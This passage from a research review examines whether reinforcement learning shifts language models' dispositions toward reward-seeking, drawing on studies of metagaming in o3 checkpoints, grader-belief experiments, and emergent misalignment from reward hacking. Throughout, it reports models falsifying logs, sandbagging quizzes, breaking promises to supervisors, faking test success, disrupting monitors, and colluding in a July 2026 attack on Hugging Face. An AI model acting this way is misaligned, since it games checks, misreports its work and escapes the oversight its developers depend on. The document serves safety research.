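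A behaviour can therefore start as a product of reinforcement learning in one model and reach the next through pretraining text. Suppose a first model uses some strategy in one attempt in 10,000, and reinforcement learning multiplies the odds by 100, raising the rate to about 1%. The developer adds the successful attempts to the pretraining data of a second model, which also uses the strategy 1% of the time after pretraining. If reinforcement learning multiplies the odds by 100 again, the rate reaches about 50%.

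Researchers who compared the second model before and after training would correctly conclude that it already had the strategy, but they would miss the first hundredfold increase because it is now part of the starting point. A KL penalty would not account for that increase either, because it keeps the model close to a reference model already trained on the transcripts. Testing whether a prompt can bring out a behaviour in the starting model has the same weakness. For a model like Yandex's, a successful prompt shows that something in the training data taught the behaviour, but not that the behaviour appeared in human-written text.

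The loop can also run while a single model is being developed. For *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot collected successful attempts from reinforcement learning on images and fine-tuned the model on them before further reinforcement learning. It also used answers from its earlier models K2 and K2 Thinking as training examples.

Yandex cites the selection view as a reason to introduce reasoning data before post-training. This makes sense for capability. But if many developers do the same, pretraining data will contain more and more text written by trained models, and the safety inference will weaken even if the selection view is right about reinforcement learning.

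Machine-written text can pass on accidental habits along with useful ones. Yandex added question-and-answer pairs written by specialised models to its pretraining data. When a question asked how old someone was, the answers regularly included unrequested dates of birth. The resulting model picked up the habit and sometimes gave a year of birth instead of an age. It did this for other dead writers when its prompt contained an example that gave the year of Pushkin's birth. Rewriting the training pairs in more varied styles removed the problem in the cases Yandex tested. This kind of habit is easy to spot because the answer is plainly wrong, but a habit in how an agent handles files or permissions could spread in the same way without producing any visible error.

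Text written by a trained model may still be close to human practice, because the model learned most of what it knows from people. Zou and colleagues sorted the behaviour in their sessions into 27 patterns, such as breaking a problem into parts or following the connections between records, and a competent engineer would recognise the ones they describe. Transcripts converted from a human procedure are closer still. Saved reinforcement learning attempts are the most likely to depart from human practice, because a developer keeps them for satisfying a grader, regardless of method. To preserve the link to human behaviour, a developer could label each transcript by its source and keep a version of the base model that was never trained on the saved attempts.

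## Whether training in these environments changes dispositions as well as skills

Inferences about an agent's safety depend mainly on its motives, which can change independently of its skills. Knowledge about chat assistants helps researchers predict an agent's behaviour only if the agent's dispositions have stayed roughly the same.

Suppose one agent learns to direct a hundred copies of itself, which no person has ever done, but still tells its user when the work fails. A second agent repairs software as a human programmer would, but admits failure only when it expects a grader to check. Honesty tests on chat assistants would be a fair guide to the first agent but misleading about the second, even though all of the second agent's skills are familiar.

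Most of the direct evidence concerns how models respond to graders. Tasks differ, but every environment has a grader, so a habit of working out what the grader will score highly can earn reward in all of them.

### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for this habit in checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve capabilities, before o3 had any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards or oversight outside the task's scenario, much as a tabletop player might choose a move by guessing what the person running the game has planned.

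In one scenario, the model fills in a private survey that affects its capabilities in a later deployment. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse to upgrade those capabilities if the answers seem too power-seeking. A late checkpoint considered whether to falsify the copy and raised the possibility that a hidden evaluation would compare the two versions.

The researchers ran the checkpoints on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, and on OpenAI's internal tests of hard engineering work. An automatic monitor flagged metagaming in the model's reasoning. On the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% early in training to 20.6% later. The training had included no alignment tests, so the model hadn't learned this by practising on them. The model never made such remarks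 on the engineering tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

Metagaming could appear more often simply because a model's reasoning gets longer, so OpenAI checked the length. In a scenario called Log Falsification, where the model is under pressure to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also got no better at telling tests from real use when asked directly. It seems to have become more inclined to think about testing but no better at recognising it, which would be a change in disposition rather than skill.

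The increase also depended on incentives. In a quiz scenario, researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. Remarks about evaluation became much more common over training in this version, but not in one where scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment, so the model had no reason to underperform.

The study covers only part of o3's reinforcement learning and doesn't include the base model. It also doesn't compare multi-step environments with other training tasks, so we can't tell whether the multi-step environments caused the increase. OpenAI has seen similar increases in more recent training runs.

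### Words that changed their meaning

Early checkpoints rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" in their reasoning. Later ones used these words more often, and increasingly to mean whatever might be observing or scoring the model from outside the scenario. The model's use of "reward" changed in the same way. The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research organisation, loosely for anything to do with testing, deception or alignment, and wrote it more often than "OpenAI".

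Noticing the new uses took extensive reading by hand because the words are ordinary. A monitor that searched for "grader" or "evaluation" would miss much of this reasoning.

The drift in o3's vocabulary is an example of the less readable reasoning that *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* takes as evidence against pure persona selection. But groups of people also develop jargon without changing their values, and a persona learned from human writing could presumably do the same.

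### What did not change

OpenAI found much less change in what the model did. In the survey scenario, the rate of misaligned actions was high throughout training, and it rose and fell but ended close to where it started. In many of the other alignment tests, the rate stayed high or increased. Metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no case of the model taking on a villainous persona, even when it behaved badly. They also ran two tests that Anthropic had used to detect broad misalignment in models that learned to cheat, and found no misaligned answers or reasoning. The model had rarely succeeded at reward hacking in this stretch of training, so it had received little reward for cheating.

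This is all consistent with the persona selection model. Human writing describes many people who think about how others will judge them, such as students before an exam or employees before an inspection. Training might have selected a character like that, and the character would not have to be malicious.

Later alignment training did not consistently remove the habit. The table compares the last capabilities checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released.

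| Scenario | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Underperforming on a quiz to avoid a bad outcome | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Alignment training nearly eliminated both the falsified logs and the metagaming in that scenario. The model may have learned to be honest about the records, or it may have learned to consider oversight without writing about it. OpenAI is still working on a way to tell these apart. It has also seen reasoning about rewards increase again when safety-trained models went through more capabilities training, although it hasn't studied this closely.

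Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can reason about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards, or act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They tested for this by changing those beliefs and observing whether the behaviour changed too.

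They changed the beliefs by fine-tuning models on invented articles and textbooks that present a false claim as true. In one experiment, a copy of the model learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use a feature $f$, such as list comprehensions:

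$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $G_f$ means that the documents describe the grader as preferring $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that they describe the developer as preferring the alternative. If the copy whose documents say the grader prefers list comprehensions uses them 70% of the time, and the other copy uses them 20% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Both sets of documents discuss both styles, so a model that merely wrote more of whatever it had read about would show little or no gap. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models often recognise this as a test.

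The method showed a clear trend across checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more often with the grader against users, developers and a fictional European law. Their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In their scenario, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often two checkpoints broke the promise after reading each set of documents.

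| Checkpoint | Documents say graders reward finishing the task | Documents say graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that graders reward finishing the task, but it almost never did so after learning that they reward honesty. So its honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

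On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its usual level, possibly because any text about honesty primes the model to be honest. The trend was also stronger on some coding evaluations than on others. Neither checkpoint had received safety training, so these results describe the effects of capabilities training, not how the released o3 behaves.

The shorter account of the work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites related evidence from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This suggests that such awareness isn't unique to OpenAI's models, but it doesn't show how much the awareness affects Claude's behaviour.

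The persona account explains these experiments less well than it explains the rise in metagaming. Training could make a model more likely to act as a character who cares more about the marking scheme than about the employer. But the simplest explanation for the trend is that satisfying the grader earned reward, and the idea of a character adds little to this unless other traits changed too.

### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

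The strongest evidence that training can change other traits comes from models that researchers allowed to cheat. One such study is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025). Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows from training on something narrow, such as insecure code. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the Anthropic study's design and repeats it with open models.

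Anthropic used coding environments from its production training, in which a model could cheat in three ways, such as ending the test program early with a code that signals success. To make sure the model knew about the cheats, the researchers either described them in the prompt or fine-tuned a pretrained model on invented documents about them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in these environments, where cheating was rewarded.

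Models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave in a set of six unrelated tests. The documents alone did not raise the overall misalignment score, so the misbehaviour appeared only after reinforcement learning. The persona account explains this well, because each reward for cheating makes a dishonest character more probable. It also explains why telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable partly prevents the wider misbehaviour.

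Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, used two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. They trained them on competitive programming problems with the same three loopholes, and used either hints in the prompt or about 70,000 invented documents. All four models learned to cheat when the prompt contained hints, while only the Olmo models did so from the documents alone. The researchers also made the scoring stricter, so that confused or evasive answers no longer counted as misaligned. These are results from some of their most misaligned models:

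| Model and source of knowledge about cheating | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

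In the first Olmo 7B run with documents, the test about framing a colleague accounted for more than four-fifths of the misbehaviour. The rate on that test was 65% in this run and 39% in a second run that differed only in its random seed. A comparison model trained without any loopholes also became slightly more misaligned, which makes the effect of cheating on Olmo 7B less certain. The increase in misalignment was clearer for Olmo 32B.

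Training on the documents alone had already raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before reinforcement learning began, in contrast to Anthropic's result. Training on text about cheating can therefore change a model's dispositions, even if the model is never rewarded for cheating.

Small open models may also be less prone to this kind of spread, whatever the training method. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the method that first revealed emergent misalignment, its score rose by only about 4 percentage points.

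### Reward hacking without malice

Redwood Research trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a more varied set of coding environments in 2026. The models received no documents or hints about cheating, but they discovered many ways to do it. For example, gpt-oss-120b replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reported success.

Both models also cheated more often on tasks outside their training. But their scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed close to zero, except on a test about disrupting a monitor, which Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before this training. Redwood then tried to provoke a broader change by telling a model during training that cheating was a clear sign of misalignment. The model briefly stopped cheating, then resumed, and showed no new misbehaviour elsewhere. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, since they developed it after fine-tuning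 on insecure code.

Højmark and colleagues applied their method to Redwood's models. For gpt-oss-120b, the grader gap rose from 33 points before training to 86 after, while Kimi K2.5 changed far less. Redwood thinks the models learned a set of useful tricks rather than a general drive to earn reward, because the models made little effort to find loopholes in unfamiliar settings. But an 86-point gap on a question of coding style suggests that gpt-oss-120b learned something more general than tricks, at least within programming.

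Anthropic reported a similar result in August 2026. It trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad range of real reward hacks. The model became willing to take harmful or deceptive actions that it expected to earn reward in the current episode, but appeared aligned when it expected no such reward.

A model can also change internally without visibly misbehaving. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. None of its answers were misaligned by their main measure. Yet on the same prompts, the feature that responds to morally questionable characters was more active than in a comparison model. The training may have moved GPT-4o slightly towards such a character, but not enough to affect its answers.

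The starting model seems to matter too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning experiments on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. GPT-OSS models generalised cheating to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did, so results from one family of models may not apply to another.

Together, these experiments make it unlikely that reward hacking always makes a model hostile. It can do so under some conditions, perhaps when the model has read documents about cheating or already associates cheating with malice. Some models earn reward by cheating without becoming hostile, and a learned habit of seeking reward explains this at least as well as persona selection does.

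### Imitating agents that cheat

A defender of persona selection could reply that newer models have another character to select. Descriptions of coding agents that cheat on tests but are otherwise friendly now circulate online, and some have presumably entered pretraining data. A model that is rewarded for cheating might become more like those agents than like a human villain.

Adding a friendly character who cheats to the possibilities can greatly change what a model infers from one example of cheating. Suppose a conscientious Assistant cheats on one task in a thousand, while a malicious Assistant and a friendly cheat each cheat on half. If the model initially assigns 99% probability to the conscientious Assistant and 1% to the malicious one, the example raises the probability of the malicious one to about 83%. If it initially assigns 90% to the conscientious Assistant, 9% to the friendly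 cheat and 1% to the malicious Assistant, the same example raises the friendly cheat to about 88% and the malicious Assistant to only about 10%.

There is some evidence that training on text about cheating affects models' behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic fine-tuned pretrained models on invented documents that either supported or disputed the idea that models reward-hack. The documents changed how often the models cheated, and most of the change came within the first 64 training steps. This shows that the proposed mechanism is possible, but not that it explains Redwood's results. The explanation is less plausible for gpt-oss-120b than for Kimi K2.5, because gpt-oss-120b is older and less text about cheating existed when it was trained.

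If the suggestion is right, it supports persona selection but weakens the safety inference. The model would be imitating a character from its training text, but that character would be another AI system whose habits came from reinforcement learning. Training on recorded agent sessions passes behaviour from one model to the next in a similar way.

The forum post *RL creates split personas* reports no new experiments but offers a different account, in which a model with enough reinforcement learning adopts, in each context, whichever persona is most likely to earn reward there. The same model could then cheat blatantly on a coding task and be scrupulous in conversation. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as dependent on context. They point out that in ordinary chat a model might rely on what usually satisfies users, but on tasks that resemble its training environments it might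 reason about graders. If so, a model's behaviour as a chat assistant would be weak evidence of how even that same model behaves as an agent.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested found an unauthorized way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by outside researchers whom OpenAI let into its offices, concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to gather information for the group.

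The incident shows what agents with this training can do, but it reveals little about where the behaviour came from. People have written at length about cheating in exams, breaking into computer systems and colluding, so an agent could have learned these behaviours from text and combined them. It could also have learned from reinforcement learning that understanding the scorer is worth a lot of effort. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so reasoning about a hopeless situation might also explain part of the behaviour.

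The concern with the scorer resembles what the o3 studies measured. But a model that cared only about reward in its own episode would have had little reason to risk that reward for other agents. The agents that took this risk may have been imitating human teamwork or judged that helping the group would help them later.

METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, which might have shown when the behaviour first appeared. METR has since called for root cause investigations. These would examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement learning runs and whether it emerged suddenly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

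### Telling the explanations apart

Three explanations fit much of this evidence. Training may select a persona that the model already knew, it may instil a habit of seeking reward, or it may make the model more capable, so that it reasons better about its situation and sees that grading matters. They lead to different predictions:

| Observation | Selected persona | Habit of seeking reward | Ordinary reasoning |
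|---|---|---|---|
| The base model, with a suitable prompt | Can already play the whole character | Shows parts of the behaviour but no steady preference for the grader | Shows the behaviour if it can understand the situation |
| The model's beliefs about the grader change | Behaviour changes only if the character would care | Behaviour follows the grader | Behaviour changes only if grading affects the model's existing goals |
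| Unrelated traits during training | Change together, as they do in people | Change little | Change little |
| Further training on tasks of the same difficulty | Strengthens the character if its behaviour earns reward | Strengthens the preference for the grader | Changes little unless the model becomes more capable |

The growing grader gap in o3 suggests a habit of seeking reward, while the spread from cheating to other misconduct in Anthropic's models suggests that training selected a persona. Ordinary reasoning probably explains some metagaming, since the quiz scenario gives a model good reason to think about its score, but it doesn't explain why o3 thought about testing more often without getting better at recognising tests. More than one explanation could be right, even for a single model.

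The most informative experiment would track one behaviour, such as searching for the grading program, through every stage of a model's development. This habit became more common during o3's training. Researchers would measure it in the base model, after mid-training, after fine-tuning, at several points in reinforcement learning and after alignment training. If it first appeared after mid-training, it would probably have come from recorded agent sessions. A steady rise during reinforcement learning would suggest that reward was the cause.

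Three comparison runs would help identify the cause. The first would use single-reply tasks of similar difficulty, to test whether multi-step environments have an effect of their own. The second would keep the environments but use graders that are much harder to exploit. The third would use a copy of the model pretrained without agent transcripts or articles about reward hacking, to test whether models imitate cheating agents in their pretraining data.

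With 300 attempts at each checkpoint, the margin of error on a rate of 20% is about 4.5 percentage points, so a change as large as o3's would be obvious. Detecting behaviour that appears in only 0.01% of attempts would take tens of thousands of attempts.

Knowing when a habit appeared still wouldn't reveal a model's ultimate goal. A model may pursue reward for its own sake, or to avoid modification and gain influence later. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds possibilities such as a model whose goal is for developers to deploy it, whatever reward it gets. All of these models would try to meet the grader's criteria during training.

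*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* shows how hard it is to separate dispositions from skills in practice. It gives a model a simple instruction along with a stray hint that a different answer will earn more reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. Even after the researchers told it that humans would review every such case, the late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint, reasoning that the warning was a bluff.

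In the comments on the post, one reader argued that only a model seeking immediate reward would cheat so openly, because a model with long-term plans would avoid revealing them. The reply was that no one had yet trained this checkpoint to appear aligned, so even a model with long-term plans would have had little reason to expect bad consequences from cheating. Asking the model directly didn't settle the question, because it responded to almost any mention of reward by speculating at length about what the researchers wanted to hear. Fine-tuning on invented documents might avoid that problem. Researchers could lead one copy of a model to believe that high reward now would result in its modification later, and another copy to believe the opposite, then compare how hard each tries to satisfy the grader.
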